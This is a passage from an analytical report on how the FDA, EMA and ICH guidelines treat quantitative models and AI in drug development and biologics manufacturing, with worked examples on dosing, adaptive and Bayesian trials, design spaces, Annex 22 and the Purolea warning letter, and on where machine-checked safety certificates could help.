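The FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023 when it wrote its January 2025 draft guidance, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The page still describes the guidance as a draft, and the FDA's list of guidance issued up to 20 October 2026 contains no final version, so the January 2025 text is still current. Under an executive order, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it describes a regulatory framework for it as a key priority (FDA, 2026).

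### An international standard for models

ICH, the council of regulators and drug companies, has a guideline called M15 that covers models more broadly. It applies to model-informed drug development, the use of quantitative models of drugs, diseases and trials to support decisions. The EMA's medicines committee adopted it in January 2026 (EMA, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026), and the US version followed in June (FDA, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, 2026). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the final text differs little from the draft.

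M15 and the AI draft both take their main concepts from an engineering standard for medical devices, so they define influence, consequence and risk in much the same way. M15 adds a rating for model impact, which is how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. The impact is likely to be low if a company uses a simulation to choose which two doses to test in a trial, and it is high if the simulation replaces the trial.

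M15 also separates verification from validation and adds an assessment of whether the model and data are adequate for the intended use. Companies have to examine how much their conclusions depend on uncertain assumptions. Testing the model on independent data is sometimes essential, depending on the question and the model risk.

In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, and continued checks as a model or its data change. Drug Discovery News describes the principles as non-binding for both agencies. They set no minimum accuracy, so a company still has to agree on one with the regulator.

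The EMA's formal endorsements suggest which uses of AI it accepts most easily. In March 2025 it issued its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method, for AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for fatty liver disease. The FDA qualified the same tool later that year. AIM-NASH measures what has happened to a patient's liver rather than predicting what an untested drug will do, and a pathologist remains responsible for the result. PROCOVA, which the EMA endorsed in 2022, does use predictions, but in a way that controls the type I error rate even if they are poor.

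### Adaptive and Bayesian trials

For adaptive trials, regulators mostly judge a model of the trial rather than a model of the body. ICH's draft E20 guideline, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), would harmonise the rules for confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, its requirements include controlling the type I error rate, estimating the treatment's effect appropriately and protecting the trial's integrity. Protecting integrity includes withholding early results from the people running the trial, who might otherwise change which patients they recruit.

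Regulators worry about estimates because selecting promising results exaggerates the effect. In the 25-patient cancer trial described earlier, a drug with a true response rate of 30% succeeds about 32% of the time, and in those successful trials an average of 40% of patients respond. Stopping a trial early because the results look good is the same kind of selection.

The FDA's list of final guidance did not include E20 in October 2026, so the agency's 2019 guideline on adaptive trials still applies in the United States. Under that guideline, companies with complicated designs can simulate the trial at selected response rates, then argue that the type I error rate is unlikely to exceed the limit at other rates. Yang and colleagues' tiling method could replace that argument with a proof. A certificate would probably fit better here than anywhere else in the evidence the FDA already requests.

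Such a proof might also make adaptive trials easier to justify. In comments on E20, drug companies and European industry groups objected that regulators seemed to expect more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Other comments published by the EMA asked for more examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol. A certificate could settle the error rate, but the company would still have to explain why the trial needed to be adaptive.

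Bayesian trials raise a different problem, because they can count evidence from outside the trial. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of which effects seem plausible before the trial, and updates it as results arrive. Suppose the researchers in the 25-patient trial start by treating every response rate as equally likely, and declare success if the results make it at least 95% probable that the true rate is above 20%. They then need 9 responders, as before.

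If they also count 10 patients from an earlier study, 4 of whom responded, they need only 7 responders in the new trial.

| | New patients only | With 10 earlier patients |
|---|---|---|
| Responders needed out of 25 | 9 | 7 |
| Power if the true response rate is 40% | 73% | 93% |
| Type I error rate if the true response rate is 20% | 4.7% | 22% |

Data from the earlier patients are very helpful if those patients resemble the new ones, but misleading otherwise. A computer could prove every number in the table correct without showing whether the two groups are alike. Regulators have to judge that from medical evidence, such as whether both groups had the same stage of disease and the same previous treatment.

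Bayesian trials can also limit errors as strictly as conventional ones. In Pfizer and BioNTech's main Covid-19 vaccine trial, the final analysis required a probability above 98.6% that the vaccine was at least 30% effective. The companies chose their thresholds to keep the overall type I error rate at 2.5%. The FDA published a draft guideline on Bayesian trials in January 2026 and had not listed a final version by 20 October.

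| Guidance | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's seven steps | AI used as evidence | Draft since January 2025 |
| ICH M15 | Models of drugs, diseases and trials | Final in the EU and US |
| FDA and EMA principles | AI in drug development | Published January 2026, non-binding |
| ICH E20 | Adaptive trials | Draft since June 2025 |
| FDA's Bayesian guideline | Bayesian trials | Draft since January 2026 |

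### What models have replaced

The FDA had been accepting evidence from models for years before it wrote these guidelines. Its decisions show more clearly than the guidelines do how far it trusts such evidence.

| Medicine | What modelling replaced | What trials had already shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pembrolizumab, for cancer | A large efficacy trial of dosing every six weeks | The drug worked when given every three weeks, and patients tolerated much higher doses |
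| Ibrutinib, for blood cancers | Some studies of interactions with other drugs | How much a stronger interacting drug raised ibrutinib levels |
| Several epilepsy drugs, for children | Separate efficacy trials in children | The drugs worked in adults, and children's blood levels and safety data were available |
| Gabapentin, for nerve pain after shingles | Repeat trials of each dose | The drug relieved pain in two trials that used different doses |

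Pembrolizumab is the best-known case. The standard dose was 200 milligrams every three weeks, and the manufacturer, Merck, wanted to allow 400 milligrams every six weeks. This would cut infusions from about 17 a year to 9. The total amount of drug is the same, but its level in the blood rises higher after each infusion and falls lower before the next.

A simple calculation shows how much. About half of the drug leaves the body every 22 days. If a patient receives a dose D at regular intervals, and a fraction r of the drug remains at the end of each interval, the amount in the body eventually settles into a cycle with

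peak = D/(1 − r) and trough = rD/(1 − r)

For the three-week schedule, r is about 0.52, which gives a peak of 413 milligrams and a trough of 213. For the six-week schedule, r is about 0.27, which gives a peak of 545 milligrams and a trough of 145. The six-week schedule's peak is therefore about a third higher than the three-week schedule's, and its trough is about a third lower.

Earlier trials had shown that neither change was likely to matter much. Patients had received up to 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, which produces a peak almost four times as high as the new schedule would in a 75-kilogram person. Doses at the low end of the tested range had worked about as well as those at the high end. Merck's model was much more detailed than this calculation, but it also mainly had to predict blood levels and relate them to results researchers had already observed.

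The modelling for ibrutinib also filled a gap between measurements. An enzyme in the gut and liver breaks the drug down, and some other medicines block that enzyme. In a clinical study, the strong blocker ketoconazole raised ibrutinib exposure 24-fold. The company used a physiologically based model to predict the effect of weaker blockers, including the antibiotic erythromycin, and the FDA included the predictions in the drug's original prescribing information. The earlier review of such models found that most predictions of this kind are reasonably accurate once researchers have data from people taking the same drug.

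The epilepsy decisions go further, because they apply to patients outside the original trials. For seizures that begin in one part of the brain, the FDA accepts that a drug that works in adults will work in children at the same exposure. It concluded this after comparing results in adults and children across several drugs. Modellers then find the dose that gives children the adult exposure. Companies still have to study the drug's safety in children. So the evidence comes from earlier trials of related drugs as well as from the model.

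Gabapentin is closer to a case in which modelling helped to prove that a drug works. One trial in patients with pain after shingles tested 3,600 milligrams a day and another tested 1,800 and 2,400, so no dose had succeeded in two separate trials. The FDA accepted an analysis of how pain changed with dose as confirmation that the drug worked at all three doses. But the model didn't have to replace trial evidence, because both trials were randomised and had shown pain relief.

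### When regulators wanted a trial

The European Commission approved pembrolizumab's six-weekly schedule in 2019 based on modelling, but even in this case the FDA at first turned down Merck's application, in February 2020. The FDA approved the schedule that April, based on the modelling and early results from a small group of melanoma patients who had received it. The approval was conditional, so Merck could have lost it if later trials had not confirmed the benefit.

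The FDA has since published blood-level criteria for new dosing schedules of this class of cancer drugs, so that companies don't have to argue each case from the beginning. In July 2026 it was planning similar guidance for a broader group of proteins that share part of their structure with antibodies, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026).

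The FDA may ask for a trial even when its own scientists did the modelling. In 2015 it was reviewing Natpara, a hormone injection for people whose bodies make too little parathyroid hormone. Natpara could leave too much calcium in patients' urine, which may damage the kidneys. FDA reviewers ran a systems model of calcium and bone, and the results suggested that a different dosing schedule might reduce the excess calcium. The FDA approved the once-daily injection that the company had tested, but required a further trial of other schedules.

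It was unclear whether patients needed the full dose of the lung cancer drug sotorasib, 960 milligrams a day. That dose produced blood levels not much higher than far smaller doses did, which suggested that a quarter of it might work just as well. When the FDA approved the drug in 2021, it required the manufacturer, Amgen, to compare 960 milligrams with 240. In the trial of 209 patients, tumours responded in 33% of those on the higher dose and 25% of those on the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial didn't show that the doses were equivalent, and the approved dose stayed at 960 milligrams.

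Regulators therefore trust models most for estimating what happens between or close to conditions already tested in people. They occasionally accept extrapolation further from those conditions, such as from adults to children, if experience with similar drugs supports it. They seldom accept a model as the main evidence that a new drug works, partly because US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones.

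Regulators are more willing to use a model of an untested drug if it makes the first human study more cautious. In June 2026 the FDA issued a draft guideline on using quantitative systems pharmacology to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, as a starting dose for first trials in people. Such a calculation would have led to a much lower first dose of TGN1412. Researchers can discover errors in the model as they raise the dose, but if it underestimates the drug's strength, the first volunteers could still be hurt.

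### Taking a certified dose through the seven steps

Suppose a company has tested a drug in 300 patients with healthy kidneys. The drug works at an exposure of at least 10 units and becomes toxic above 40, and the usual dose of 200 milligrams gives a typical exposure of 20. The company wants an AI system to choose a dose for patients whose kidneys work half as well, none of whom have taken the drug.

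Based on laboratory experiments, the company assumes in its world model that healthy kidneys remove half of the drug and the liver removes the rest. Halving kidney function then reduces total clearance by a quarter, so 200 milligrams would give a typical exposure of about 27. Exposure varies by roughly 30% between similar patients, so about 9% of them would exceed the limit of 40, while the safety specification allows only 5%. The AI therefore chooses 175 milligrams and supplies a certificate that, in the world model, fewer than 4% of patients will exceed the limit.

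| FDA step | For this dose | What the certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | What dose should patients with half the normal kidney function receive? | Nothing |
| 2. Context of use | The AI alone chooses the dose for the next trial | An exact definition of an unacceptable dose |
| 3. Model risk | High influence and high consequence | Nothing |
| 4. Credibility plan | Describe the model and data, plan tests, verify the code | A way to verify the calculation |
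| 5. Carrying out the plan | Compare predictions with measurements | Quick confirmation that the calculation is correct |
| 6. Report | Give the results and any departures from the plan | A file that the FDA could check for itself |
| 7. Adequacy | Decide whether the evidence justifies the dose | Possibly a guaranteed upper limit on the dose |

In step 3, a certified model gets the same risk rating as an uncertified one with the same job. The rating depends on the model's influence, which is determined by what other evidence exists, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. Neither depends on how carefully the company has checked its calculations. The certificate therefore doesn't reduce the demand for evidence about patients, which matters for the commercial case.

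Suppose the laboratory experiments were misleading, and healthy kidneys remove 80% of the drug. Clearance in the new patients is then 40% below normal, not 25%. At 175 milligrams their typical exposure is 29, and about 15% of them exceed the toxic limit. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but the share of patients at risk is four times the figure it gives.

To find this error, the company would have to give the drug to people with poor kidney function and measure its level in their blood, probably starting with a lower dose. A study of 20 patients would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a discrepancy this large. It would also reduce the model's influence, since the dose would no longer depend on the model alone.

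A proof could contribute more if it covered a range of assumptions, as M15's requirement to examine uncertainty suggests. If the kidneys might remove anything from 30% to 90% of the drug, a dose of 130 milligrams would put fewer than 5% of patients above the toxic limit throughout that range. A proof would cover every value in the range, while ordinary simulations would test only a selection. But if the true figure were 30%, about 8% of patients would receive too little of the drug to benefit. The company would have to accept that or pay for the kidney study, which could narrow the range and make the proof less necessary.

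A certificate could also support adding controls, one of the FDA's options in step 7. The company could prove that its software never exceeds a dose limit set by doctors, whatever data it receives.

### Whether any regulator has credited a proof

No drug regulator has publicly credited a machine-checked proof about a model of patients. M15 and the AI draft don't mention formal proofs, although both let companies decide how to verify their code. Regulators keep much of what companies submit confidential, so a company may have submitted such a proof without outsiders knowing.

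Regulators accept ordinary mathematical proofs about statistics. The EMA relied partly on mathematical arguments when it endorsed PROCOVA, and the usual methods for testing trial results early are based on published theorems. A company could replace some of these arguments with versions that a computer can check, and the regulator would not have to accept a new kind of reasoning.

Infusion pumps, medical devices that deliver drugs into a vein, also provide a precedent. FDA researchers have used formal methods to study the pumps' software, and since 2014 the agency has recommended that manufacturers submit an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about safety to evidence. A formal proof could be part of that evidence. It might show, for example, that the pump always stops when it detects air in the line, but it wouldn't show that the prescribed dose suits the patient.

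For a drug model, a certificate would mainly save reviewers time. Under M15, companies are already expected to make their data and code available, so reviewers can rerun an analysis and look for mistakes. With a certificate, they could confirm a calculation without rerunning it, provided they trusted the checking program and understood the specification. They would then have more time to examine the data and assumptions, which the certificate would not verify.

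### Slow regulators or weak models

Some people in the industry think regulators are too slow. The FDA's AI guideline has been a draft for almost two years, while AI has improved enormously. Tala Fakhouri, who was the FDA drug centre's contact for the draft and has since left the agency, told RAPS that companies need more guidance on using AI to run trials. Companies may never submit details of such systems, but FDA inspectors can still examine them. A company that doesn't know what an inspector will accept may decide not to use AI at all, even if it has a certificate.

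Leadership changes could cause further delay. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI was still a top priority. Meanwhile, the agency had quickly expanded its own use of AI. It had introduced a language model called Elsa to help staff write and summarise reports, and the number of AI uses it reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

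The pembrolizumab decision also supports this complaint. European patients could get infusions every six weeks about a year before Americans could, and later trial results agreed with the model. For a drug with so much human data, the extra caution probably brought little benefit. Clearer rules at the time might have spared Merck the first rejection. The FDA responded sensibly by publishing criteria for similar drugs, which did more to speed up decisions than a formal proof of Merck's calculations would have.

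But the case for caution is much stronger when the question is whether a new drug works. Most drug programmes fail in phase 2, and Pfizer's painkiller PF-04457845 failed even though it acted on its target as expected. If regulators had approved drugs like this based on a model, patients would have taken ineffective medicines, and nobody would have had a control group to reveal the mistake.

Regulators' caution broadly matches this record. They accept models of drug levels in the blood much more readily than models of disease, which have been much less accurate. Most of the delays that companies could reasonably hope to shorten are in writing guidance and approving new dosing schedules for familiar drugs, and proofs would help with only a small part of either.

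Better AI could change this by producing models that predict trial results reliably, and regulators could test such models without giving up any trials. Before each phase 2 trial, a company could file a prediction with the FDA, then compare it with the result. If 30 trials succeeded at the 28% phase 2 rate reported earlier, someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 22 times, so a model would have to do clearly better than that.

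The FDA's proposed pilot programme to study how AI could improve early-phase trials might be a good place to collect such forecasts. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have called for clearer objectives and specific measures of success. A record of forecasts made in advance would be one such measure and would give regulators direct evidence about the model gap.

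## How regulators treat models and AI in drug manufacturing

Regulators are more used to models that help run a factory than to models that predict what a drug will do to patients. For decades, automatic controllers have held tanks at a set temperature and acidity without anyone approving each adjustment. Companies can also compare a model's predictions with measurements from every batch, and release tests provide a further check. According to RAPS's *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*, companies increasingly include models of their manufacturing processes in applications to the FDA, for both biological and conventional drugs.

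### Freedom to adjust the process

Regulators normally approve a manufacturing process along with the medicine, and a company may need permission to change the process. The ICH guideline Q8 lets companies propose a design space, meaning the combinations of materials and settings that they have shown to give acceptable quality. Once regulators approve the design space, the company can change materials and settings within it without filing anything.

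Suppose experiments show that the share of clumped antibody in a culture, in percent, is roughly

1 + 0.5(T − 36) + 5(pH − 7)

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and pH is the usual measure of acidity. The limit is 2%. Raising the temperature to 37.5 degrees gives 1.75%, and so does raising the pH to 7.15. Doing both gives 2.5%, which is too much. A separate range for each setting would have to be narrow enough to rule out the bad combinations, while a design space can allow warmer cultures whenever the pH is low enough.

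FDA's *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers* (2012), which ICH endorsed, allows companies to describe a design space with ranges, equations or feedback controls that adjust the process as it runs. Because companies typically develop the design space in small equipment, the document advises them to check that it also works at commercial scale, but they don't have to repeat every experiment there.

This arrangement suits a certificate well. An engineer could use a model of the heating and of the acid and alkali supply to prove that a controller keeps the temperature and pH inside the design space. The proof wouldn't need a model of how cells make antibody, because the company's experiments link the settings to quality. If the formula might be wrong by 0.3 percentage points, the engineer could use a limit of 1.7% instead of 2%. At pH 7, that lowers the highest permitted temperature from 38 to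 37.4 degrees.

### Low, medium and high impact

The same ICH advice grades process models by how much the quality of the product depends on them.

| Impact | Typical use | What the company should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Improving a recipe during development | An account of how the model influenced decisions |
| Medium | Defining a design space, or many of the controls used during production | Assumptions, inputs, outputs and important equations, and a comparison of predictions with measurements |
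| High | Replacing a laboratory test of the product | Full details of the data and model, tests on separate data, a justified standard of accuracy, and a plan for continued checks |

The same model can have different impact grades for different uses. Suppose a model uses sensor readings to estimate how much of the antibody carries the sugar chain G0. If staff use the estimate to spot unusual batches, and a laboratory still measures G0 before release, the model's impact is probably medium. If the company releases batches based on the estimate, the model's impact is high.

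The second use is real-time release testing, in which measurements made during production replace some tests of the finished product. It would be valuable for antibodies because some laboratory results take weeks. The company would normally run the model alongside the laboratory test at first and compare the results, and might repeat the comparison later.

According to the FDA, models that control a process usually have medium or high impact. A certificate wouldn't lower that impact rating, just as it wouldn't lower the FDA's risk ratings for models of patients. But companies can rely on existing knowledge when they validate well-established models based on physical laws. For a bioreactor model, they wouldn't have to show again that matter is conserved, and could concentrate on testing the growth rates.

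European regulators have considered a similar approach. EMA's *Preliminary QIG considerations regarding pharmaceutical process models* grades models partly by whether they describe a process, predict its course or adjust it in real time. The grade also depends on how often staff make other checks, how well the model performs and how serious a wrong decision would be. EFPIA, which represents the European drug industry, objected that a model used only to design a process could receive a medium grade, where ICH would usually give it a low one. The objection is reasonable because tests of the finished process should reveal most design errors before patients receive anything. Staff have much less time to catch a mistake when a model adjusts a live culture.

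### Continuous manufacturing

In continuous manufacturing, ingredients enter and product leaves without a break. EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) mainly covers production lines in which two or more steps are directly connected, such as a perfusion culture that feeds straight into purification. It explicitly allows companies to use models that predict quality and adjust the process in real time.

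When something goes wrong on a continuous line, the company can divert the affected material and keep the rest. To do that, it has to know how long material stays in each vessel. In a well-mixed vessel, the share of a brief disturbance that remains after time t is

e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time that material spends there. If τ is 5 minutes, less than 1% of the disturbance remains after about 23 minutes, and the company can start collecting product again. But if τ is really 6 minutes, 2.2% remains at that point.

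Under Q13, companies should add a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. For a proof to cover every value of τ from 4 to 6 minutes, they would have to divert material for about 28 minutes. The guarantee would add only about five minutes of diverted product per disturbance, much less than the wide safety margins needed for an untested drug.

A wider range of τ doesn't help if the vessel stops mixing properly. The FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance on keeping batches uniform, gives the example of powder that sticks to a mixer's walls. A model that assumes uniform mixing can't detect this problem, so the model gap exists even in a setting much simpler than a cell culture. The FDA knew of no case where a company had shown both that a process model's assumptions would stay valid in routine production and that staff could tell if they didn't.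 It therefore concluded that companies can't rely solely on current models to control a process.

Industry groups replied that models alone are enough to judge whether a batch is uniform, and that ruling them out could hold back new manufacturing methods (RAPS, 2025). The FDA's position seems reasonable because it asks for very little extra. Companies can combine a model with sensors in the production line, and in some cases with indirect measurements, instead of removing samples for laboratory testing. A formal proof wouldn't resolve the FDA's objection because it would start from the same assumptions as the model.

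The guideline was still a draft in February 2026, according to FDA. It covers finished drug products but not active ingredients, so for an antibody it would apply to steps such as filling vials, and not to the bioreactor. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to the bioreactor, because living cells can change in more ways than a powder can.

The draft is more encouraging about automatic adjustments. Quality staff typically don't have to approve each minor change if they approved scientifically justified limits in advance and review the production data before accepting the batch. By the same logic, an AI system could change a bioreactor's feed every few minutes within approved limits.

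### Models that keep learning

In 2023, the FDA invited comments on AI in factories in a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing*, which was not official policy. The paper listed possible uses of AI in designing and controlling processes, detecting faults and finding patterns in complaints. The FDA also acknowledged that there were few standards for validating AI models that affect quality.

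A model that keeps learning creates two further problems. Companies normally validate a model before using it, then change it only through a formal procedure. If the model changes itself, it is hard to say which version the regulator approved and which changes the company has to report. A company that changes how it makes a biological medicine may also have to show that the new product is comparable to the old one. The FDA asked how companies should do this when a learning controller could alter the growing conditions slightly with every batch.

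Industry wanted regulators to allow such systems. In its comments, BIO (2023), a trade association for biotechnology companies, listed inspection systems that would keep learning from production samples and controllers that would adjust the settings of individual production steps.

Two draft guidelines followed in January 2025, one on uniform batches and the other setting out the seven-step framework for AI used as evidence. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the framework also covers manufacturing. Neither draft resolves how a company should validate a controller that keeps changing.

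The European Union proposed much firmer rules in 2025, in a draft annex to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. *Annex 22* applies to AI models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. It allows only models that are both static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output).

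Under the draft, generative AI, large language models and models that continue to learn "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies could use generative AI for less critical work if qualified people were responsible for checking that its output was suitable.

These rules may change. EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that draft Annex 22 had attracted about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected a final version by the end of the year. EMA's workshop announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, reports that the comments suggested support for allowing generative AI. At the workshop, held on 30 June and 1 July, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether some decisions were too critical for such models, whatever the safeguards. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's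 *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic products. Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as probably the first FDA enforcement action to cite the misuse of AI as a breach of manufacturing rules. The AI wrote documents and didn't control any equipment.

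The FDA letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had also used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA concluded that the company had broken the law by failing to review these documents properly.

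Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, the legally required demonstration that a manufacturing process reliably makes an acceptable product. The company told inspectors it hadn't known about the requirement because it had never appeared in its AI agent's output. The FDA treated this as excessive reliance on AI, but didn't object that the agent was unvalidated.

The Purolea case establishes that a company can't blame its software when it breaks the rules. Purolea had stopped production, but if it resumes, its quality staff must review and approve anything an AI agent contributes to work such as writing procedures. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites a lawyer's view that the FDA is not against AI in general. The FDA's warning letter supports that view, since it explains how Purolea could use AI in future. But the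 letter is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a well-tested bioreactor controller, because the plant would have failed its inspection even if it hadn't used AI.

A certificate might not have helped Purolea. Software could have proved that the AI-written documents were consistent with one another even though they omitted process validation. Only a specification that required process validation would have exposed the omission, and someone who knew the law would have had to write that specification.

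### Whether the rules favour a certified controller

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI could argue that Annex 22 helps their case. A certificate normally applies to one fixed controller, and retraining the controller would invalidate the proof. Fixed controllers are also a better fit for the draft. Its requirement for deterministic output applies to the AI model, so the culture can still behave randomly, as it is assumed to do in proofs that bound the probability of failure.

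Companies might use AI only during development and keep it out of the plant. An AI system could search for a good control rule, express it as a short set of equations and supply a certificate. The plant would then run only the equations. The ordinary rules for computer systems would apply, because the draft covers models that acquired their abilities from data and excludes software that people programmed explicitly. People would still have to review the AI's work, but it would be short.

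However, most of this advantage comes from freezing the controller. The draft would apply equally to a fixed neural network without a certificate, and it doesn't mention formal proofs. It requires independent test data, accuracy standards agreed in advance, and a record of which inputs influenced the model's decisions. The AI must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

That last requirement could be demanding if the company judged performance by failed batches. Suppose a plant currently rejects 5% of its batches. To be 95% confident that the new controller is no worse, the plant would need 59 batches in a row without a rejection, more than a year's production at 50 batches a year. The company would probably choose a measure that gives results faster, such as how closely the controller keeps glucose to its target. A certificate could support the company's case, but under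 the current wording it couldn't replace the tests.

Certificates could become more useful if EMA relaxes its ban on models that keep learning. At its workshop, EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails (safeguards around an AI system) are reliable, and how they could remain effective when the AI changes. The backup controller in Dalrymple's plan is a possible answer. Its proof holds for any action the AI might propose, because the verifier blocks unsafe ones. The AI could therefore keep learning without invalidating the proof. The company would still need a model of the cells that stays accurate as they change.

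### The cost of changing anything

Even if a controller is frozen, the plant around it changes as manufacturers replace equipment, change suppliers and move production to new sites. Under Q13, a process model is specific to the equipment and its layout, and a large enough change may require the company to redevelop and revalidate the model. Under Annex 22, the company would have to assess every change to the model, the system or the process, and fully justify any decision not to retest.

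Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives the example in Pharmaceutical Online of a drug company that trained an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, using data from a site that made sterile products, and then used it at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and rated every problem as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

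While a controller is out of use for revalidation, the plant also loses the savings it provides. In the earlier estimate for manufacturing, AI saved a plant $3 million a year, or $2 million after the cost of the model. If a major change puts the controller out of use for three months, the plant loses $750,000. Two such changes in a year would reduce the net benefit to $500,000, and three would eliminate it.

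A certificate could shorten the interruption because it makes the assumptions explicit. The earlier proof about feeding required the cells to consume at least 0.75 grams of nutrient per litre per hour when the concentration was at its limit. If a new cell line consumes only 0.625, engineers can put that number into the same proof and find that the highest safe feed falls from 19 to about 16 litres an hour in a 10,000-litre culture. A neural network validated only by testing would offer no comparable shortcut and might need a new set of test batches.

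The shortcut covers only the nutrient limit. A new cell line may attach different sugar chains to the antibody, so the company would have to test quality again and probably show that the medicine was comparable to the old one. New equipment is easier if it is identical to the old, because Q13 allows a company to increase output by copying a whole production line and using the same controls on the copy. One certified controller would therefore be much more useful to a manufacturer with ten matching bioreactors than to one whose ten bioreactors all differ.

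### Whether regulators have approved an AI controller

It is unclear whether any regulator has approved a closed-loop AI controller for a biological medicine on sale. Such a controller measures a process and adjusts it without human approval. The FDA reported in 2023 that several manufacturers had described advanced control systems combining AI with knowledge of the process. It named no products and didn't say whether any of the systems were used to make medicines for sale. The models in applications for biological medicines don't necessarily use AI or control anything. In 2025, Pfizer's platform was only for developing processes.

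An approved controller may exist but be confidential, and without a public case, other companies can't see what evidence was enough for approval. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss unusual control strategies with its specialist teams early in development.

Existing guidelines suggest that a company would have to test the model on batches not used to build it, confirm that it works at commercial scale, and keep checking it against measurements. The company could start by letting the software recommend feed rates while the existing controller ran the culture. That would test the software's predictions but not how cells respond to its decisions, so the software would eventually have to control a real batch.

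For that first batch, the company could limit the software to feed rates it already knew were acceptable, such as 14 to 18 litres an hour. This wouldn't require a sophisticated certificate, because engineers can program a pump to stay within a fixed range. A proof would add more if the safe range depended on several changing conditions, such as cell mass, temperature and acidity, and no simple limit would be both safe and useful.
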